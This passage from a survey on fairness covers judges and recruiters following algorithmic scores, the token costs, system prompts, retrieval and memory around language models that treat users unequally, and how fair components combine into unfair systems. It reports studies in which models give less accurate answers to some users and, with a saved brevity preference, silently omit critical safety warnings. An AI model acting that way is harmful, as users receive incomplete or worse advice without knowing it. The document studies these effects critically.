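where c is the average prediction without the score, t is the average with it, and r is the score. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

When the score was lower than people's own predictions, it had about the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. For example, people who would predict a 40% risk alone and then saw a score of 50% would raise their prediction to 46.8% for a Black defendant and 45.4% for a white one.

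Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for white defendants (22.0%). This difference seems to come mainly from criminal records. After Green and Chen accounted for other characteristics, race was no longer significantly related to these departures from the score. Participants apparently added risk for earlier arrests and convictions that the model had already counted, and the Black defendants had more of them on average.

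The harm in this experiment was modest. The difference in how far high scores raised predictions was about one percentage point, and seeing the score made participants more accurate overall. Their rate of false alarms (predictions of trouble for people who caused none) fell from 17.7% to 14.8%, with similar relative improvements for both races. Using the model's scores alone would have lowered the rate to 10.1%. The participants were also members of the public with no power over anyone's freedom, so judges might behave differently.

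Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores influenced judges in felony cases, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores.

### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky's change in law made it possible to study judges more closely, because it added a recommendation without changing how the score was calculated. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared bail decisions before and after June 2011. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so any change in their treatment would probably have happened anyway. Albright subtracted that change from the change for low- or moderate-risk defendants. Here "lenient bail" means the judge did not require money.

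| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| Lenient bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Increase linked to the recommendation | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |

The same recommendation therefore helped white defendants almost twice as much as it helped Black defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so only part of the gap came from who received the recommendation.

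Most of this racial gap came from differences between judges, so it doesn't necessarily mean that individual judges treated Black defendants more harshly. Judges in Kentucky work in particular counties, and in more than half of the counties, under 5% of defendants were Black. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A tester who looked for bias within each judge's decisions could miss the gap.

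The reason those judges responded less is unclear. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that this protection may be weaker in racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The law made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase may come from the score itself. Albright (2025) estimates that judges already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, this later version of the paper finds that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off, compared with 50% in the earlier version. The later version leaves the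 racial comparison out of its abstract and conclusion, so the figures in the table deserve some caution.

### Recruiters and AI recommendations

An experiment reported by the University of Washington (2025) suggests that human reviewers may copy a biased model's mistakes, even though companies often rely on them to catch those mistakes. According to HR Dive, 528 participants chose candidates for 16 jobs from fictional, equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated them to control how biased they were.

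Participants who saw no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those who saw biased recommendations tended to favour the same group as the AI, whether white or non-white. When the bias was severe, they followed the AI about 90% of the time. The original bias came from the simulated model, but the human check did little to stop it. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants may have used the recommendation as a convenient way to choose between them. It is unclear whether people would follow it as readily if one candidate were clearly better.

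*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of both on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than automatic matching alone did, and more deliberation led to fairer results.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A recruiter who searches a database has to form an opinion before seeing any recommendation, whereas participants in the experiment could start from the AI's choice. The lists also came from ordinary work, where recruiters may have used different methods for different jobs. A company could test the effect of the screen directly by showing all its recruiters the same recommendations but making a random half record their own choice first.

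### Who switches the tool on

A model can also widen a gap because some people don't use it. Airbnb, the home-rental website, offers hosts an optional tool called Smart Pricing that sets their nightly price. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021) studied how hosts' income changed after Airbnb introduced the tool.

Before then, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar locations. Hosts who adopted the tool charged 5.7% less on average but earned 8.6% more, presumably because they filled more nights. According to the Rotman School of Management, Black hosts who used the tool made an extra $13.92 a night, compared with $5.22 for white hosts. This closed 71% of the earnings gap among hosts who used it.

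But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt it, and the gap among all hosts grew. Tech Brew (2021) reports an increase from $19.80 to $23.70 a day, presumably without the same adjustments for property and location.

The researchers attribute the wider gap to unequal adoption, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Suppose 50% of white hosts adopted the tool and 29.5% of Black hosts did, a rate 41% lower. The average gain across all white hosts would be 0.5 × $5.22, or $2.61 a day. Across all Black hosts it would be 0.295 × $13.92, or $4.11 a day, so the gap should have narrowed by $1.50. Something else must have widened it, such as hosts without the tool losing bookings to cheaper competitors. In this example, those hosts would have to lose more than about $7.30 a day each.

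This would fit Tech Brew's description of hosts who didn't opt in as at a major disadvantage. Other changes in the market could also have contributed, since hosts chose whether to use the tool. The researchers also had to infer each host's perceived race from profile photos, using another model that may have made mistakes.

Unlike the calculations about exposure, this study measures what people earned. It doesn't establish that a screen caused the difference in adoption, and Tech Brew describes the cause as unclear. Black hosts may have seen the offer less often, found it less convincing or had less reason to trust Airbnb with their prices. Airbnb replied that use of the tool on active American listings had risen by more than 50% in three years as the company educated hosts about the benefits.

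The pricing model may need attention too. It reportedly ignores race and sets similar prices for equivalent properties, but the researchers found that demand for Black hosts' properties responds more strongly to price. The best price for a Black host may therefore be different, so the tool could be helping Black hosts less than it could even when they turn it on.

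## How do the parts around a language model treat users differently?

Suppose a bank adds a chat assistant, built on a large language model, to its loan website. A tokenizer splits each customer's message into small pieces, and the bank puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the message. A search step may add passages from the bank's documents, and a memory may add facts from earlier conversations. The model processes all this as one long text, so the parts around the model can cause two customers who ask the same question to get different answers or run up different costs.

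### Tokenizers

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, called tokens. Engineers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the two adjacent pieces that appear together most often in a large sample, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, a word like "mortgage" may become one token, while the Khmer word for it stays split into many. Khmer words also start as more pieces, because the usual way of storing text uses three bytes for each Khmer letter and one for each English letter.

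Suppose a message takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language. At $2 per million tokens, a million such messages cost $40 in English and $120 in the other language. If the model can read 6,000 tokens at once, 300 of the English messages fit, but only 100 of the others. Researchers call the ratio the tokenization premium:

premium = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English original

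Here the premium is 3. Petrov and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 and found premiums of up to 15. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended an earlier comparison of prices in English and Japanese to 21 more languages.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) used current tokenizers to count the tokens in professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. Some of the token premiums are below.

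| Language | OpenAI | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The median premium across 124 translations was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Serval promotes his own French tokenizer, but these counts are for other companies' products, and anyone can repeat them with the public files.

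A language's script explains part of its tokenization premium. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the premium for Tamasheq, a Saharan language, fell drastically when the text changed from its own script to Latin letters. But Tahitian uses Latin letters and still needs more than twice as many tokens as English, and Hindi's premium varies from 1.34 to 4.56 in the same script.

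The sample used to build the vocabulary strongly affects the premium. Serval built several tokenizers with the same method, vocabulary size and amount of text, and varied only the share of French. The French premium fell from about 1.82 with no French in the sample to 1.17 with 25% French. Increasing the share to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and raised the English count by 3.8%.

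The tokenizer falls between the model and the parts around it. Engineers fit it to data, as they do a model, and replacing it requires retraining at least part of the language model, which was trained on that tokenizer's tokens. But a tester can count tokens without running the model, so the extra cost comes from the tokenizer and the price list.

Switching models reduces the extra cost only if the new model has a better tokenizer. OpenAI used the same tokenizer for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family, so switching between them would not change the premium. Switching from Mistral's tokenizer to Gemma 3's would reduce the Khmer premium from about 14 to 2.4.

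Billing rules can widen the cost gap between languages. Many products resend the whole conversation with each new message, and some providers charge a higher rate for long prompts. Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 on longer ones. Serval simulated a long task that added 5,000 tokens per turn in English and 41% more in French. The French version reached the higher rate at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. In between, each French turn cost about 2.8 times as much as the English one, because the higher rate doubled the existing ratio of 1.41.

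A token count can be low because the tokenizer has discarded text. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer, replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a single "unknown" token. A tester should therefore check that the tokens convert back into the original message.

Token counts also measure cost and space, not the quality of the answers. *TokEval* (2026) states this limit for its own fairness measures. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages in which languages that needed more tokens also got less accurate answers. The tokenizer may not have caused the errors, since a language that is rare in its sample is probably rare in the model's training data too. These studies also don't show who finally pays. The bank in the example would receive the bill, and its customers would notice only if the bank limited the length of their conversations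 or didn't offer the assistant in their language.

### System prompts

The company that builds a model and the companies that use it in products can each write a system prompt, which users normally don't see. A bank might use one to tell its assistant to be brief, avoid legal advice or bear in mind that it is talking to a pensioner.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested in *Position is Power* whether it matters where such a fact about the user appears. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "Muslim", "union leader" or "deaf", and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which newer versions have since replaced. One condition put the user's identity in the system prompt, and another put it in the user's message.

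In their first experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of user. A separate program scored how negative each text was. For each group described, the researchers took

range = highest negative score for any audience − lowest negative score for any audience

and averaged the ranges. A large range means that a model describes the same people very differently depending on who is asking. The average range was larger when the identity was in the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but practically zero (−0.003) for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who often lack courage. When the user's own message stated the same identity, the model gave a neutral description.

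The second experiment used 40 scenarios in which a model had to rank four cases for help, such as patients waiting for an organ. The user's identity had no bearing on the cases. To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which for rankings without ties is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of patients and disagree only on B and C, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. When the identity was in the system prompt, the model also answered in a caricature of Black American speech. In five of the six models, stating an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than stating it in the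 user's message did.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt named the identity and included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that describes centrists the way a nationalist might is arguably following that instruction. The results show that this system prompt changed the output, but the instruction may have contributed more to the change than the position did.

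*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, a larger study, found the opposite effect of position. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They revealed the user's age, sex or race in six ways and looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the system prompt led to differences in one of the 24. An explicit statement in the user's message led to differences in 20, and earlier conversations with real people, which only hint at who the user is, did so in nine.

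Weeber and colleagues suggest that the user's message has more influence because it comes later in the text, and that a model may take an explicit statement as a request for a personalised answer. The gap between one and 20 could come from either or both, because it compares a name in one place with an explicit statement in another. The disagreement with Neumann and colleagues may come largely from their extra instruction, although the tasks and models differed too. A tester could settle it by moving exactly the same sentence from one place to the other.

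Some of the differences would matter to users. When the user's age was stated explicitly, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and recommended medical attention to them over 10 percentage points more often. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's group. But most of the tasks required a yes, a no or a number, and neither study tracked what people did with the advice.

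Changing the model could remove this kind of harm or make it worse, since GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted so differently to the same prompts. Some other system prompts put users at a disadvantage with any model that obeys them. For example, if the bank instructs its assistant to reply only in English, customers who read English poorly will be worse off whichever obedient model it uses.

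### Document stores and search

The model wasn't trained on the bank's current rules, so developers let the product look them up. They split the bank's documents into passages and store them. An embedder, which is a smaller trained model, converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It also converts the customer's question, and the search step adds the passages with the closest numbers to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

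The language model receives only the passages that the search returns. If the bank's documents explain how to prove a salary but not how to prove casual earnings, a casual worker will probably get a vague or invented answer whichever model is used.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how much the embedder matters. They asked questions that a man or a woman could correctly answer, such as who is a famous athlete, and scored the answers from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). They then connected 20 embedders with different leanings to each of six language models and kept the documents the same. The results fitted a straight line:

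bias of answers = s × bias of retrieved passages + bias of the model + error

Here s is the model's sensitivity. At 0 the model ignores the passages, and at 1 it fully passes on their bias.

Without any passages, all six models favoured men, with scores between −0.51 and −0.67. The largest, Llama 405B, gave balanced answers only when the embedder favoured women with a score of 0.32, or roughly two passages about women for every one about a man. On political questions, the models were less sensitive and differed more. Changing the mix of documents while keeping the embedder and the model fixed again changed the bias of the answers in proportion.

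The order of the passages also affects bias. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues gave four models several passages at once and controlled which group appeared at each position (*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). A weighted sum over the positions predicted the bias of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. The weights differed between models, and some were negative, so putting a passage about a woman in one of those positions made the model slightly more likely to choose a man as the answer.

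Both experiments are about who appears in the answers, not who asks. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to testing how users are treated. When testers added an irrelevant demographic detail to a question, the search returned different content in 28.52% of cases, most often when the detail was about race. The different content wasn't necessarily worse, though, and almost any added word can change the results of this kind of search. A fair comparison would also add a neutral detail, such as the user's favourite colour.

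A document store can make a model's answers less fair even when none of its entries are unfair. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave four models document stores in which between 0% and 100% of the entries were unfair. In one task, the models predicted whether a pupil's reading score was high or low, and the unfair entries gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. Across the tasks, 20% unfair entries were enough to produce biased answers, but fairness often fell with a clean store too. The researchers' explanation is that the added text made the models more confident. On questions with no clear answer, the models answered "I do not know" less often and picked a stereotyped answer more often.

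The effect depends heavily on the model. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) tested the same models with no search, with BM25, which matches words, and with Contriever, a learned embedder. The table gives the overall unfairness score, where lower is better.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.431 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

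Nearly all the unfairness measured for the small Llama model appeared only with search, and the choice of search method more than doubled it. Mistral was about equally unfair in every setup. A developer who saw only the last column might blame the two models equally.

Llama's very low score without search may not mean that it was fair. Hu and colleagues noticed that weaker models can look fair because they guess at random or refuse to answer. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their own scoring would measure no bias in a system that refused every question.

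Changing the model may increase or reduce the effect of bias in retrieved passages on the answers. A gap in the documents is harder to fix this way, because the new model can't report a bank rule it never receives.

### Saved memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and reuse them later. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have this kind of memory, and they usually seem to add the saved facts to the model's input at the start of each conversation. The memory then works like a system prompt that the product writes about each user.

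Users don't always choose what ChatGPT's memory contains. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 1,058 conversations in which the memory had changed, selected from records that users had donated. Of the 22,971 messages in them, 2,050 triggered an update, and the system made most of these updates without the user asking.

A saved name can reveal a user's likely sex or ethnicity. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this affected ChatGPT's answers. The researchers generated answers to the first messages of real conversations, varying the user's name, and used another language model to compare the answers. The comparison showed no significant difference in quality by sex or race, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers. The stereotype rate was higher for stories, at above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo,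 the oldest model tested, and below 1% for the others.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and the model it used for comparisons agreed with human raters less well on race than on sex. But the low rates fit the later finding by Weeber and colleagues that names in the system prompt rarely made a significant difference.

A model's memory of a user usually contains more than a name. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding. Each question describes a situation, such as a man unexpectedly getting a promotion, and asks what he most likely feels. The correct answer does not depend on who asks. They wrote 30 user profiles in two versions, one with money and good connections and one without, and placed them in the models' memory. They report significant changes in accuracy in 11 of the models.

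| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

For Claude and Llama, most of the drop in score came from having any user profile. Claude lost about 11 points with an advantaged user and almost three more with a disadvantaged one. The test had only 33 questions after the researchers removed doubtful ones, so three points is about one question. Qwen2.5 scored lower with the advantaged user than with the disadvantaged one. The results are stronger evidence that irrelevant memories distract models than that models are generally biased against poor users.

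A saved preference can do harm without mentioning any group. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions, each with a hidden risk. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the questions, and Cahyono reviewed them. In one, the user has an attached garage and asks where to put a generator out of the rain, so a safe answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. Each model answered with and without a line in its memory saying that the user prefers short, simple answers. The table shows how often answers left out a critical point.

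| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the line in memory, 78% to 96% of the answers that left out a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can be safe. In one 23-word reply about the generator, the Gemini model told the user to keep it at a distance.

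Memories about a user's character had a smaller effect. A note that the user was anxious and bad with numbers clearly increased omissions in three of the five models. The models also wrote such notes after a single remark in an unrelated chat. Earlier, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models gave worse answers to people with less education or weaker English. A memory could make such a problem last, because a user who once mentions struggling with forms may get less complete answers for months.

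Cahyono's main comparison is between memories, not groups, but a group gap follows if some groups save the preference more often. Suppose 40% of customers who read English as a second language ask for short answers, compared with 10% of the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the first group would miss a critical point in

0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 16% = 35.2%

of answers, and the others in 20.8%. With GPT-6 Luna, the rates would be 7.2% and 4.8%. A better model would shrink the gap from 14.4 percentage points to 2.4, but some of it would remain.

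The bank could also keep its model and change how the product uses the memory. Cahyono ran a harder test in which the memory described an anxious user who likes brevity, and the user asked for a simple answer. When each model had to list the essential points before receiving the user's profile, four of the five left out less than they did with a one-line instruction never to omit important information.

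## Can a system be unfair when every part passes its own test?

Suppose a recruitment website requires applicants to pass two filters. Tested alone on all applicants, each filter passes half of group A and half of group B, so both satisfy statistical parity. In group A, the same people pass both filters, so 50% get through. In group B, passing one filter is independent of passing the other, so only 25% get through. The system as a whole therefore fails statistical parity, selecting applicants from group A at twice the rate of group B.

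Those tests miss how the results overlap. The share of a group that gets through is

P(pass both) = P(pass first) × P(pass second, given a pass on the first)

which is 0.5 × 1 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 for B. A tester who ran the second filter only on people the first had let through would see pass rates of 100% and 50%. Theorists call this the problem of composition: when does fairness in the parts carry over to the whole?

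### Stages that multiply

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, studied hiring in two stages, where a company first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They compare true positive rates, but they let a stage favour the minority by a factor of 1 + ε to correct for known bias:

P(pass | minority, qualified) ≥ (1 + ε) × P(pass | majority, qualified)

If the interview stage has a factor of 1 + ε and the hiring stage has a factor of 1 + δ, the whole process has a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). The proof applies the multiplication rule above to the qualified people in each group. If both stages have a factor of 1, qualified minority applicants do at least as well in the whole process as qualified majority applicants.

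It also follows that two unfair stages can make a fair process. In one of their examples, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, with equal shares of each group qualified. Qualified minority applicants are three times as likely as qualified majority applicants to get an interview, but only a third as likely to get a job once interviewed. On average, the minority gets 5 of the 20 interviews and 0.2 of the two jobs, or 10% of the jobs, which matches its share of the applicants. Removing the bias from only one stage would make the outcome less equal.

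The result depends on three assumptions: nobody gets a job without an interview, the test of the hiring stage covers only people who were interviewed, and both stages count the same people as qualified. Bower and colleagues call the last assumption troublesome because the people choosing interviewees may judge CVs, and a good worker may have a poor CV because nobody showed them how to write one. In the invented example below, the interview stage selects 80% of the people with strong CVs in each group and nobody else, and the hiring stage selects half of the good workers it interviews.

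| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 100 | 100 |
| Also have a strong CV | 90 | 60 |
| Get an interview | 72 | 48 |
| Get the job | 36 | 24 |

Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard, but the true positive rate for the whole process is 36% in A and 24% in B. The hiring stage may not be able to make up the difference. If only one or two people from a group reach the interview, the company can hire all of them and still not equalize the rates.

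### Treating similar people alike

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use a stricter condition called individual fairness. People who are similar for the purpose of a task should have similar chances of the favourable result:

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p_u and p_v are the two people's chances, and D measures from 0 to 1 how much the people differ for that task. The theorems take D as given, but choosing it in practice is hard.

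Their first result is about advertisers competing for one space on a web page. For example, two people may be equally qualified for a job, but one has a new baby. An employer bids to show each of them a job advertisement 80% of the time. A grocery service bids for the new parent 50% of the time and for the other person 10% of the time, which is fair if the two people's interest in groceries differs that much. If the grocery service always outbids the employer, the new parent has a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) of seeing the job advertisement, while the other person has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8).

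Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, there are individually fair bidding rules that become unfair when they compete, however the website settles ties. The proof constructs such rules, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Dwork and Ilvento expect it to be common, and cite Lambrecht and Tucker's study of career ads, in which ads meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because of competition for some people's attention.

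The paper also proposes a remedy in which the website first picks one advertiser at random, using the same odds for every visitor, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both people in the example see the job advertisement 40% of the time. However, more advertising spaces are left empty, and the new parent now sees no advertisement 35% of the time, up from 10%.

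A second kind of composition arises when one success is enough, as with a student who needs a place at any college. Suppose two colleges each admit one student with probability p and another with probability q. The gap between their chances of at least one place is

(p − q) × (2 − p − q)

The gap widens if p + q is less than 1 and narrows if it is more. If one applicant has a 50% chance at each college and the other has a 1% chance, the gap grows from 49 percentage points to 73. If their chances are 90% and 50%, it shrinks from 40 points to 24. This is the idea behind one of their positive results, that the combination is fair if every college is fair and gives every applicant at least a 50% chance.

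When a person must succeed at two tasks, the tasks may measure different things. In another of their examples, a university admits ten students of equal ability, and its aid office gives each the same chance of full funding. Two can afford to attend without it, but the other eight need some or all of the money. If ability should decide who attends, the result is unfair, even though the admissions and aid offices each treated the students equally by their own standards.

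A system can fail a group fairness condition even when combining its parts narrows the gaps between individuals. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of admission to each of two colleges, while half of group A has a 100% chance at each and half has 50%. Both groups average 75% at each college. If everyone applies to both, the average chance of at least one admission is 93.75% in B and 87.5% in A, so statistical parity fails, even though the gaps between individuals have all shrunk. Dwork and Ilvento regard this as a technicality. A tester who found the 6.25-point gap would still have to report it if the product had promised parity.

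### When results depend on other people

Decisions also affect one another when places are limited. If a company considers applicants in the order they apply and stops when the jobs are filled, its employees' friends have an advantage because they hear about the jobs first. Dwork and Ilvento prove that shuffling the applicants before applying a fair selection rule removes this advantage, much as shuffling would even out the penalty in Canvas's grading queue. But shuffling requires a complete list of applicants. If a company must decide on each applicant immediately, in an order it doesn't control and without knowing how many will come, no method can guarantee fairness.

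In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) consider a company that picks a team and later scores its members, for example to promote the best one. They show that scoring members fairly within each team isn't enough to make the whole process fair. For example, the company could divide everyone into teams, choose one at random, and score all its members 1 if it is a particular team and 0 if it is any other. Everybody has the same chance of selection and teammates always get equal scores, but two equally good people on different teams can get opposite scores.

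A well-intentioned policy can produce the same pattern. If a company always puts minority employees on a team with a more experienced mentor and then promotes the best performer, the mentor keeps getting promoted. An auditor who checks only that the selection is fair and that teammates get fair scores will miss the problem.

If a person's score does not depend on their teammates, any individually fair selection keeps the whole system fair. Otherwise, the selection must give similar people similar chances of landing in teams where they would get similar scores. Dwork and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, and that the selection's designer needs to know only how far later scores may vary between teams, not the scoring rule itself. The company can therefore change its bonus scheme without redesigning its hiring, as long as the new scheme stays within those limits.

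### Recommenders with several models

Counterexamples show that fair components can combine into an unfair system, but a developer wants to know whether they usually do. Recommender systems are useful to study because they often multiply scores from models that different teams built. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) begins with a small example of failure, in which a bookshop ranks four books by the chance of a click multiplied by the expected rating.

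| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either score alone puts one book from each group in the top two places, which gives the groups equal exposure if both places get the same attention. Ranking by the product of the two scores puts both white authors' books on top, because multiplying penalises a book with one high and one low score more than a book with two middling scores.

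They then prove a condition under which fairness carries over. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each group's log scores and their sums are symmetric, each median equals the mean. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so when both groups have the same median log score on each component, they also have the same median total log score. The four books do not meet this condition, since the median log score corresponds to a score of 0.20 for the non-white authors and about 0.24 for the white authors.

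The more useful evidence comes from a large working recommender, unnamed in the paper, that combines a click model with two models of user satisfaction. The researchers paired each item a user had clicked with an unclicked item from the other group and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 58.6% of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 74.1% when it came from the other.

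To test a repair, the researchers adjusted the stored scores of one component at a time until its own gap was zero. This reduced the system's gap to between 7.4 and 12.1 points, depending on the component. Adjusting all three reduced it to 2.2 points. That remaining gap comes from how the components are combined, since each component's own gap was then zero. When they retrained the models to be fairer, on slightly different data, retraining one left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points and retraining all three left 1.3.

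Fairness in the components therefore carried over fairly well to the whole product, probably because the components' scores were correlated. In simulated data where one group's scores on two components moved in opposite directions, matching the groups' scores on both cut the exposure gap only from 0.54 to 0.25. A cruder adjustment left a gap of 0.39 when applied to both components, but 0.15 or 0.23 when applied to only one. A developer can run the same check on stored scores before changing any model.

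### Users who want different things

Wang and colleagues are concerned with the items in the ranking. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, mostly researchers at LinkedIn, ask how useful recommendations are to the people who receive them. Their framework has three layers. A retrieval step cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands, several models predict what the user will do with each one, and a serving rule picks the item with the highest weighted sum:

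score = α₁ × chance of a click + α₂ × chance of an application + …

The weights α are settings, and companies usually apply the same ones to everybody. Suppose one job has a 60% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application, and another has 20% and 40%. Group A values clicks at 0.8 and applications at 0.2, while group B values clicks at 0.2 and applications at 0.8. If the website uses A's weights, it shows everyone the first job. That job is worth 0.50 to A, the best A could get, but 0.20 to B, which would have got 0.36 from the second job. This gap remains even if the predictions are perfect for both groups.

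Hsu and colleagues divide the difference in usefulness between two groups into three parts. The first is the difference between people who have the same features but belong to different groups. The other two arise because each group includes some kinds of people who are rare in the other. They prove that the first part has an upper limit, which grows with the models' errors and with the distance between the shared weights and what each group wants. Accurate models alone therefore can't rule out a gap, though the limit doesn't prove that one exists.

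They show that if retrieval finds better items for one set of users than for another by ε, the first set's advantage is at least ε times the smallest preference weight, even with perfect models and ideal serving weights. This is because later layers can't recommend a job that retrieval never fetched.

They also tried a search method that chooses shared weights to improve both total usefulness and equality. On three public data sets and a synthetic one, it produced more equal results than random search or a search for usefulness alone, although on one data set average usefulness was slightly lower than with random search. The researchers simulated the differences in preference between groups, so the experiment doesn't measure how large those differences are among real users. The framework also covers only the top recommendation on a single visit.

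### Does this apply to a database or a screen?

Most of these theorems are about parts that take a person or an item and return a yes, a no or a score. Some of the results still apply to parts that don't do this, such as a database or a screen.

The multiplication rule holds for any step that a person can pass or fail. The broken loan form let through 80% of the women who would repay, so it multiplied their true positive rate by 0.8. Record linkage works the same way if its only errors are missed matches. A tester can treat the form or the linkage code as an extra filter and measure its pass rate for each group.

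The theorems on individual fairness are harder to apply to parts that change a value. A pulse oximeter excludes nobody, but its errors differ between patients, so a model that treats similar readings alike can treat similar patients differently. The theorems are about similarity between people, so they would apply only if the tester checked the sensor and the model together.

Dwork and Ilvento point out that if a fair classifier labels each person and everything afterwards depends only on the label, the final result is fair too. Under that condition, a screen that shows the label would do no harm. But Kentucky's judges responded differently to the same recommendation, and a candidate's exposure in a ranked list depends on who else is in it. In both cases the result depends on more than the label, so the guarantee does not apply.

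### Loops

In many products, the output determines which data the system collects next. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from the people it approved. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to model such a loop in software that uses crime records to allocate police patrols.

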